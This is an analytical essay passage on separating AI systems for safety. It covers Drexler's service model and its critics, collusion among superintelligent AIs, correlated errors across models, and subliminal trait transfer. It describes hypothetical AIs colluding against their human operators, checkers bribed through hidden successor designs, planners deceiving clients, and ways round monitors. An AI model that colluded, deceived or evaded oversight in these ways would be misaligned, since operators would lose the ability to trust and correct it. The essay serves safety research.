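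He denies that such a collection must act as a single agent, since its members can compete and criticise one another. But he sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and warns that interacting services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

Some services would be built to make others safe, for example by attacking a new system before its release. Commenting on Shah's summary, the writer Wei Dai objected that the most important of these safety services might arrive too late. A service that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society needs a very broad understanding of the world, but the services that invent the technology may not need one.

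### Checking the boundaries of opaque parts

Drexler assumes that people will remain unable to interpret the inner workings of a trained network, so his safety reasoning concerns a service's inputs, its outputs, and what it can get from elsewhere.

A service cannot use information that was in neither its training nor the inputs it receives in use. It can infer some things it was not given, but only up to a point. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone, without any knowledge of language. When services are joined in a chain, a planner that never had a piece of information cannot pass it on to a searcher, even in a code that no person understands.

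The argument is sound, but it gives little protection in Drexler's favourite example. He wants the translator to train on very broad collections of text because this improves its translations. After such training there is little that it cannot know, and only its task and incentives still limit it.

In Shah's account, services interact through clearly defined channels, which makes the system as a whole transparent even though each service is opaque.

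Drexler adds that the pattern of requests is informative even without reading their contents. A service that organises food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery, so a monitor should raise the alarm if it calls on one that synthesises neurotoxins. Similarly, a monitor that saw all three searches for the former partner together might recognise their purpose.

If a channel carries numbers that people cannot read, developers can train another network to look for a particular kind of information in them. Drexler restricts this method to representations that are not deliberately obscure.

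The last step is to supply a capability from outside. Suppose a service in training has access to a reliable chemistry tool that takes little computation to use. Pressure to save computation makes the service less likely to learn the same chemistry itself, and whenever it needs chemistry it has to make a call that people can log, limit or block. This works only while calling the tool is easier than learning the skill. If calls are slow or often fail, the service will learn the skill in training instead. The method also does nothing about skills the service had before it got the tool.

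Separate parts are also easier to test. Drexler gives the example of a model that predicts what people would approve of. Testers can examine this model on its own, whereas an agent with the same ability and its own goals might have a reason to deceive them.

### Faults in tightly coupled systems

Charles Perrow gave a different reason to separate parts in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are a normal product of some systems. He looked at how interconnected the parts are and at their coupling, which is how quickly and strongly a change in one part affects the rest.

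A chemical reactor is tightly coupled. A rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which changes the pressure and the flow of heat at the same time, and operators have little chance to improvise. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay, so people can step in, substitute a part or repeat a step. For AI, this suggests putting pauses and checks between modules and making each module replaceable without retraining the others.

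Checking each service's output can make a long job more reliable. Suppose a job passes through 20 services, each of which independently introduces a fault 2% of the time, and any fault spoils the result. The job then succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine faults out of ten, the fault rate per step falls to 0.2% and the job succeeds about 96% of the time. These figures are invented, and they assume that the checks are no worse at catching the kinds of faults the services tend to introduce.

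Dividing a system into modules does not by itself make it loosely coupled. If every service acts on the previous one's output within milliseconds, a fault can spread through twenty modules as fast as through one network. Pauses between services protect the system, but a company in a hurry will be tempted to remove them. Drexler mentions fault isolation only in passing, as one consideration in deciding how finely to divide a design.

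### Does end-to-end training win?

Shah accepted much of the model but doubted that services would stay competitive. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had overtaken systems engineers had assembled from parts, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expected services to come first because structured designs need less computation, but he expected a single integrated agent to outperform them at most tasks later. In correspondence with Drexler, he specified that with enough computation, data and model size, an integrated system outperforms a modular one on any particular task, though the modular one should better handle situations unlike its training.

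Drexler replies that broad ability is not one end-to-end task. He could not see what inputs, outputs and measure of success would train a single system well to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research. He expected end-to-end training to produce good components, which developers would then combine. Components can also learn from a wider range of situations than a single job offers. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn how children do this from playgrounds.

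In the correspondence, Drexler suggested that services which often work together could be trained jointly and could exchange internal vectors. Shah replied that this would give up the safety benefits. For example, a language service might supply a translator, a spelling corrector and several text classifiers, all of which send their errors back to it during training. Its vectors would increasingly suit those services, and people would find it harder to tell what information any of the services holds. A diagram of the system would still show separate services, but nobody could read the messages between them.

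### The essay and the overseer

Richard Ngo, whose hopes for readable communication between separate AIs came up earlier, was sceptical after several conversations with Drexler. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His example is the essay he was writing at the time. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, which he constantly revised as he wrote, and he drew on varied background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay, because the second would need most of the first's information, and each new paragraph could change how the ideas were understood.

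Ngo allows that advanced AI may have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, because networks that learn their own structure will do better. He adds that if Drexler dropped that requirement, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the whole brain would be as dangerous as any other agent. He also points out that people use much the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, merging them saves effort, and the merged system starts to look like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

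Even if the services stay narrow, something has to decide which of them to use. Ngo calls this part the overseer. It needs a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning to combine services for any task that comes up, and it probably has to work over long periods to carry out complex plans. So the overseer lacks the limits that were supposed to make the other services safe, and if it has goals of its own, it can use every service to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, but the dispute is then again about whether such a design could compete.

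In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai pointed out a related gap. Suppose a planning service is asked to cure cancer. The service is bounded, since its job ends when it delivers a plan, but the plan might include deceiving anyone who would try to stop it. Shah agreed that the danger could move from the service into the plan. He thought it would be easier to find and fix there, but admitted he couldn't really say why.

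Drexler doubts that anyone would assign medical research as a single task. Different systems would run experiments, model cells, review proposals and manage budgets, and people would approve the steps that already require approval by law. He also wants to remove a planner's incentive to manipulate its client. A planner rewarded for results maximises P · V, where P is the chance that the client adopts the plan and V is the plan's value once adopted (a rejected plan counts as zero). Because the planner can raise P by misleading the client, Drexler would reward it for V alone.

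Suppose an honestly described plan is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of adoption, while a plan with a misleading description is worth 8 and has a 90% chance. The misleading plan scores higher under the first reward, by 7.2 to 5, and the honest one scores higher under the second, by 10 to 8. The second reward removes the incentive to persuade, but V still has to include the harm a plan would do. Drexler accepts that this depends on how well people and other services assess the options.

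Ngo expects people to drop out of the process anyway. He argues that a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice only causes delay, so companies will connect the advising and executing systems and may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler told him that he agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. In his report, Drexler is more optimistic about strategic decisions, which rarely need machine speed. He argues that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and that leaders will want to keep the final choice. This is persuasive for nuclear strategy, one of his examples, but less so for a firm whose competitors no longer wait for human approval.

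### General models in specialised jobs

Neither side of the 2019 debate said much about foundation models, which soon became dominant. Developers train these models once on very broad data and then adapt them to many tasks with little extra effort. The essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, argues that Drexler's model left them out.

The essay uses invented prices to compare training a separate model for each task with adapting one general model. In its example, each separate model costs $1 trillion, while the general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion. Automating one task costs $1 trillion either way, but automating a hundred costs $100 trillion with separate models and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Specialised models are still useful because a small model adapted to one job is cheaper to run. But most of them will derive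 from a few shared base models and may inherit the same flaws.

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and accepted part of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model could provide many. He conceded that this weakened his argument about complexity considerably, though not decisively. He also conceded that general agents were easier to build than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a structured group, and he pointed out that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

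His claim about end-to-end training has proved the least accurate. Next-token prediction provides what he could not picture, a single format for inputs and outputs and a single measure of success that together cover conversation, translation, programming and much else. This weakens two of his three safety steps. A service adapted from a general model starts with most of that model's knowledge, so its known inputs rule out very little, and it may already have the skill that a designer wants to supply from outside. The third step, the readable channel, remains more workable because language models can pass their work to one another as ordinary text.

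### Which prediction fits the systems of 2025 and 2026?

From the outside, today's AI looks much like Drexler's picture. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one inscrutable agent. In his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler finds that systems with several components have become dominant and that orchestration, the coordination of their work, has become central. He has a stake in that conclusion, but there are good examples among the demonstrations at the 2026 CAIS conference, which shares his model's initials by coincidence. HearthNet runs a smart home with several language-model agents in specialised roles. They coordinate through a standard messaging protocol and a shared record that keeps its history, which is close to what Drexler meant by a defined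 channel.

Sherlock, another system from the same conference, fits both predictions. It traces a software error from the report through the monitoring data to the code, then proposes a repair. It resolves 41% of cases in about nine minutes, compared with 4.2 hours by hand. Its tools are bounded services with defined channels, but a single agent carries out the whole task.

Internally, the components fit Shah and Ngo's views better. Kimi-Researcher owed its gains to end-to-end training, without any division into roles. In Anthropic's team of research agents, the roles come mostly from written instructions to general models, and few of the limits that Drexler wanted to build in through training are present. The team's large lead over a single model shows that dividing the work can improve results. But every member was a general model, and some of the gain may come simply from using more computation,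 so the lead doesn't show that narrow components can compete.

Ngo's essay example has also held up fairly well. Anthropic's team of agents divides up the searching, which splits easily, but leaves the overall question to a lead agent, which does the job of Ngo's overseer. The lead agent is an orchestrator, a model that divides a task and hands the pieces to others. In both this team and Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator is a capable general model rather than the set of bounded services Drexler would have wanted.

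## Whether separate superintelligent systems would collude

Keeping capable models apart achieves little if they act together anyway. Yudkowsky expects any group of AIs far more intelligent than people to cooperate. Drexler argues the opposite in a short chapter of his 2019 report, and the two debated the question online in 2022.

Drexler wants to use superintelligent oracles to work on AI safety problems, without assuming that any one of them is honest. Some would propose answers and others would criticise those answers, and he expects the group to be more trustworthy than its members. This fails if the critics and proposers collude, that is, act together against the interests of the people using them. He assumes that developers can build such oracles and control what information each receives in training and in use.

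### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier and pairs each with its opposite. His 2019 list had five pairs, and his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds a sixth, on communication. The 2025 version also matches each obstacle to collusion with a design choice that developers might make anyway, for quality or convenience. Drexler describes most of the conditions in a few words, so the reasons in the table come partly from ordinary game theory.

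| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Why it matters | Ordinary design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Every extra member might refuse | Ask several competing systems for proposals |
| The plan survives some refusals | One refusal spoils the plan | A single honest critic can expose a lie | Use varied critics to find bad answers |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Similar systems can predict each other and may want the same things | Give proposers and critics different, often conflicting, objectives |
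| Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Partners have to agree on a plan | Connect components sparsely, to avoid unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | One-off decisions that others can barely observe | Partners can punish a betrayal only if they see it and meet again | Apply a fixed model that keeps no memory between problems |
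| Everyone knows the circumstances, and knows that the others know | Systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | Joining is risky for a system that cannot tell who else will | Give each system only the information its task requires |

Adding systems makes collusion harder only if a single refusal is enough to stop it. Suppose each critic independently has an 80% chance of going along with a lie. The chance that all of them go along is about 51% with three critics and 1% with twenty. But if the operators follow the majority vote, the lie succeeds when more than half of the critics go along with it, and the chance of that rises from about 90% with three critics to 99.7% with twenty.

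One reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both can be right, because a coup can succeed with partial support, while a lie to the operators fails if one critic exposes it and the operators listen.

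### What isolation contributes

Isolation fully meets only one of the six conditions, the limits on communication. It helps with two others, because isolated systems cannot observe each other's actions and they learn less about who else is involved. It does not make the systems more diverse, which has to come from differences in their training data, starting weights and goals. Developers can make each decision a one-off by running a fixed model that keeps no memory of earlier problems, whether or not the systems are connected. Drexler made his original case without the two conditions on communication, although he already assumed that developers control each system's inputs.

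Like the research assistant's checker, a critic needs to see the work it judges, so Drexler's arrangement always has at least one channel.

In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a small game to show how collusion can persist despite repeated precautions. Every day, each of two agents has a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns the thief 1. If the other agent stops it, that agent earns 1 and the thief loses 2. No theft seems able to succeed, because the other agent always gains by stopping it.

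But both agents do better if they can bind themselves to a rule: I will stop you if, and only if, you stop me. If the designers rule out binding promises, repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the agents leave each other alone until one of them interferes, and from then on they stop every theft. An agent that keeps to this arrangement earns 1 a day. One that steals and also interferes earns 2 that day and nothing afterwards. If a reward tomorrow is worth δ times the same reward today, keeping to the arrangement pays when

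1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which means that δ must be at least ½. Agents that care only about today have a δ of 0, so for them the arrangement collapses. This is the benefit that Drexler expects from one-off decisions.

A single round is not completely safe either. The agents might read each other's reasoning, send messages, or use anything they can observe about each other as a code. Even if isolation prevents all of this, both might still steal by reasoning about how the other reasons, as superrational players do. Christiano compares these precautions to keeping a cookie slightly higher than a thief who badly wants it can jump.

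### Systems trained on one action at a time

Christiano was nevertheless not very worried about collusion, because the agents in the game plan for their total future reward and developers could train systems differently. They could score each action by itself. In the simplest mathematical case, called convex, training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Gradient training then comes with a guarantee about its results over T rounds:

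Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R(T).

Bᵢ is the situation in round i, fᵢ is the system at that point in its training, and ℓ is the loss. f′ is any fixed alternative system, and R(T) is a margin that grows more slowly than T. Suppose f′ stops every theft. Stopping a thief always scores better at that moment, so in the long run the trained system has to do almost as well as f′, which means stopping nearly every thief, even if it might have gained later by holding back.

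Large neural networks are not convex, and Christiano concedes that training might produce a sophisticated agent that colludes for its own reasons. He would not rely on conflicting long-term goals to keep several agents under control. His optimism depends on the premise that training on immediate results produces systems that care only about immediate results.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that do have long-term goals. He thinks it arrogant to suppose that people could keep twenty much more intelligent AIs from cooperating if all twenty would gain by it. The AIs may find a strategy that the operators never considered. It could even be a simple one, in which each AI models the range of minds the others might have, estimates how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate is high enough.

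*AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect disaster, gives an example of collusion. One AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by approving the designs, and the designer never needs to find out what the checker wants.

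A second version requires no commitments. The designer hides a new superintelligence in its design, built so that a superhuman checker can see that it would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker learns of the offer from the design itself, so closing every other channel between them would not prevent the deal.

People cannot join such a deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell whether it will keep its side. Yudkowsky adds that people who could reason reliably about the code would not need several AIs. They could bargain with a single one, or build one that they knew would cooperate with them.

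His conclusion requires AIs that can reason about one another's code, at least probabilistically. The first version of the example also requires them to verify commitments, which he says rules out human-level AIs. He accepts that developers could get weaker AIs not to cooperate.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), an essay by Thane Ruthenis, argues that an alliance needs none of this. Ruthenis imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet more often and understand each other far better. Each finds out what the tribe has offered the other and uses it in their negotiations, and they eventually make a deal at the tribe's expense. They succeed because they can communicate more easily with each other than with the tribe. Isolation is a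 good answer to this story because it removes that advantage, but it is a much weaker answer to Yudkowsky's.

### When collusion pays

The dispute can be reduced to four quantities. Let s be the value that a system places on successful collusion, h the value it places on honest work, and c the value of a failed attempt. Let q be the chance that every partner it needs will join. If honest work is better than failure but worse than success, colluding pays when

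q > (h − c) / (s − c).

If success is worth 100, honest work 10 and failure 0, q only has to exceed 10%, as in Wolf's button game. That threshold rises to 90% if honest work is worth 90.

Yudkowsky's conclusion requires q to be high, because the AIs can predict each other, and s to be far above h, because they want things that people would not give them. Drexler disputes both, arguing that q is lower when the systems are numerous, diverse and ignorant, and that h is close to s for a system that values only its present task, since it gains little from half a universe. A reader who agreed with Drexler pointed out that developers would stop using a model they caught lying, which makes c very low for a system that wants to stay in use and so raises the threshold.

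Drexler also thinks that greater intelligence could work against collusion. An isolated superintelligence that can infer the existence of others like itself can also infer that there are systems unlike itself, including some that judge its answers, and so see that deception is risky. But this only works if the judges' actual goal is to catch lies. A judge that learned some other goal in training may accept an offer like the one in Yudkowsky's example.

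### Can developers train opposed goals?

Yudkowsky allows that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have reason to betray each other, but merely different goals are not enough. Suppose two AIs each want to control the universe, and each counts control as 1 and anything else as 0. If they overthrow people and toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. If people shut both down, each gets 0, so they prefer to cooperate. They lose this incentive only if each counts the other's victory as −1, because the coin toss is then worth ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0, the same as being shut down.

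Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can give AIs such precisely opposed goals with current training methods. Another participant replied that this is easy, since a developer can train one system to maximise a quantity and the other to minimise it. The training objectives would then be opposites, but the goals the systems learn may not be. MIRI's list includes the warning that training on an exact objective does not make a system pursue that objective in new situations. Christiano claims only that two systems trained to play a zero-sum game would have difficulty finding a deal that helps both. He accepts that they would still have some common interests, because both might gain by changing the game.

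The same participant argued that an alliance between AIs with different goals would be temporary, because each wants to control everything in the end, and that people might be equally good allies. If some of the AIs were partly on humanity's side, they could form the core of a rival coalition. This argument requires people to have something to offer, and some of the AIs to care about them already. Ruthenis suggests that AIs could avoid a later fight by giving all their resources to a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals,

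U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ measures how well an outcome serves AI number i and wᵢ is its agreed share of influence. They would have to know how to build an AI with a specified goal. If people knew how to do that, they could build a safe AI directly.

### The burden of proof

Drexler claims that developers can design some groups of AIs that would not collude, contrary to the view that every group would. An example of a group that colludes therefore does not refute his claim. In the online debate, he told Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem.

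Yudkowsky replied that nobody will produce a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences contains one that would betray the others, but he wanted to know which sets developers can produce by gradient training before somebody builds a disastrous AI. Adam Jermyn, another participant, thought Drexler's standard was unhelpful because researchers choosing between approaches need to know which are likely to work.

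Drexler is right about the logic, and his argument is a good reason to research such groups. But operators who relied on one would need evidence that their own group does not collude, not just that a safe group could exist.

Drexler also objects to picturing the systems as twenty minds. He treats intelligence as a property of systems that perform tasks well, and prefers to say that systems work "at a superintelligent level". A large company, for example, can do things that no individual can, although nobody in it is superhuman. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes an arrangement in which models compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose between the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor them and report to people.

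Drexler argues that language models show this is possible, because they learn a great deal by predicting text and can imitate agents without having goals of their own. His conclusion depends on the components staying that way even at very high levels of ability. That was easier to assume in 2022 than it is now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents for long tasks.

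### One narrow system

Yudkowsky also asked what use AIs too weak to collude would be, since somebody else might build a stronger and more dangerous one six months later. Drexler answered that systems with limited jobs in engineering, planning and simulated attacks could help people build strong defences first, so that a stronger AI's plans would have little effect.

Yudkowsky would prefer to build a single AI that thinks only about one technology, such as nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). AIs that watch each other for deception have to think about minds, other AIs and deception itself, so they practise the kind of reasoning that collusion requires. The narrow AI would start with no knowledge of these subjects.

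An alarm would go off if the AI began to think about any mind, human or artificial. The developers would then have to abandon the whole line of research. If they only interrupted the thought and carried on, a similar thought would eventually get past the alarm. Yudkowsky expects either plan to fail, but he thinks people would be much safer with the narrow AI. That plan still relies on separation, but it keeps the AI away from knowledge about minds instead of keeping modules apart.

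The plan needs a technology powerful enough to prevent disaster that an AI can design without thinking about people. One reader doubted that anybody could know this in advance. The alarm also has to recognise thoughts about minds, yet MIRI's list describes the inner workings of such networks as almost entirely unknown. Developers would also have to train the narrow AI separately, on carefully limited data, because an adapted general language model would bring its knowledge of people with it.

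### Pairs, large groups and copies

One participant in the discussion found Drexler convincing about large groups of AIs that people design carefully, but agreed with Yudkowsky about two AIs in an unrestricted game. He gave the example of debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge, and expected collusion to become almost certain as the AIs became more intelligent. A pair needs only one agreement, and there is no third AI to expose it. A large group is safer only if its members differ enough that some would refuse to collude, and if one refusal is enough to spoil the plan.

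He also favoured giving AIs jobs in which collusion would achieve little. Some programs search a huge number of possibilities by a method that guarantees a correct result, but they need good guesses about where to look first. An AI can supply these guesses. Bad guesses slow the search but can't make the program accept a wrong answer. This works only for problems that people can state precisely enough for such a program.

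It is hard to assemble a varied group of systems from copies of one model. Jermyn pointed out that copies have no reason to betray each other if they reason superrationally, and that nobody knows how to train them to reason more narrowly. He thought this kind of collusion was reasonably likely. Vladimir Nesov noted that instances of the same model can behave very differently when they receive different instructions. Different instructions give them different roles, but they still share whatever goals are in the weights.

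Drexler agreed that using copies of an AI requires care. Copies give the same answer to the same input, whether or not that answer is deceptive, so he would often count them as a single source of information. Limiting communication still helps, because copies cannot coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge, and without a shared clock they have trouble timing a joint action. He added that plans to trust a single AI are riskier still, and that many jobs, such as proposing and criticising, need systems that are not copies.

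Developers may have few different systems to choose from. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. By his count, this amounts to roughly ten minds, which would be too few for an operator who wanted twenty different critics of that quality.

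## Separately made systems that fail alike

Several critics can miss the same flaw without colluding. This is an example of correlated failure, in which separate systems fail on the same input more often than they would if their errors were independent. The classic test of this was done long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, N teams write the same program without contact with each other. All N versions run on each input, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. Airbus used a two-program variant to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. Reliability calculations for such systems assumed that versions written separately would fail independently.

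John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, counting a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

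Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chances that no version fails and that exactly one fails are

P₀ = Π (1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ · Σ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ),

so two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. The published statistics imply about 126 such inputs in the million. The real number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Distance was no protection either. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, where independence predicts about two.

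Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision of this task. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Programs with quite different faults also failed together, because the same unusual inputs triggered those faults.

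Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method at UCLA, blamed the result on a casual process and "classroom programmers". In a later experiment with six programs, he and his colleagues found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The six-program study did not test whether failures coincided. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which limited how much the programs could differ. A NASA experiment with twenty programs from four universities also found that the programs did not fail independently.

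Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, because a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. They concluded only that calculations assuming independent failures can overstate reliability, and did not claim that the method never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the old specification to 23 models in five agent systems, using three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one is sometimes enough.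 Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of those from different systems.

Voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which two good ones can always outvote. Voting could not remove the faults that many programs shared, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

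### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two systems err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems err on exactly the same inputs. The chance that both err is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each system errs 10% of the time, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. Independent systems therefore fail together 1% of the time, while systems with a correlation of 0.5 fail together 1% + 0.5 · 9% = 5.5% of the time. When the first system errs, an independent second system is right 90% of the time, but a correlated one is right only 45% of the time.

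The formula also shows that improving accuracy can reduce joint failures more than increasing diversity. Halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers the joint failure rate from 5.5% to about 3.3%, while halving both error rates lowers it to about 2.6%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, saw this in practice. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of 15 open-weight models to detect whether each model took a claim to be true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

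For a panel of k systems with an average correlation ρ̄, statisticians use an effective number of independent votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ̄).

At a correlation of 0.5, ten systems count as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of systems can count as more than two.

### Language models from different developers

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong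 answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Having the same developer raised agreement only slightly, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjustment for accuracy and, on the second, for other features such as architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

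In a simulation of hiring, twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have gotten none.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of these items are ambiguous, and "wrong" only means that a model disagreed with the majority of a hundred people. But people disagreed with that majority far more independently of each other, with an effective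 number of votes of 5.8.

Pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the systems fail together. Suppose three systems answer four questions. In one group, each system is alone in missing one question, and all three miss the fourth. In another group, each pair of systems misses one question, and nobody misses the fourth. In both groups, every system misses two questions and every pair shares one miss, but only in the first do all three systems miss the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happened among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems wrong, so no vote among them could have corrected those answers. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

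In Kim and colleagues' data, the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even across developers and architectures. They cite a concurrent study by Goel and colleagues that found the same pattern with a different measure. The questions may explain part of this. A very good model mostly misses questions that have one tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key, and other good models will miss those in the same way.

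Separately made systems do not always fail alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of the two best, Claude and Gemini, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. A low correlation on one kind of task therefore does not guarantee a low correlation on another.

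In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' answers to open-ended requests are, since such requests have no wrong answers to compare. They gave 100 requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, turned the answers into vectors and calculated their cosine similarity. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

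Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that answers to the same request will inevitably be similar. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether it is unusual. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. For isolated oracles to tell the same lie, they would need an answer about as common as that one.

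### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model by training on its output, even if nothing visible in that output carries the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. After this training, the student names cats much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

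Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, and they supported the finding with a proof. In simplified form, suppose that both models start from the same weights and that a little training has shifted the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the outputs for some input change with the weights, so that the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights shift by

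Δₛ = η · JᵀJΔ,

where η again sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two shifts is

Δ · Δₛ = η · |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. Training the student to imitate the numbers tends to move it in the direction that also produced the teacher's love of cats. The proof does not establish how far the student moves, and it does not hold if the student started from different weights, because its J is then different.

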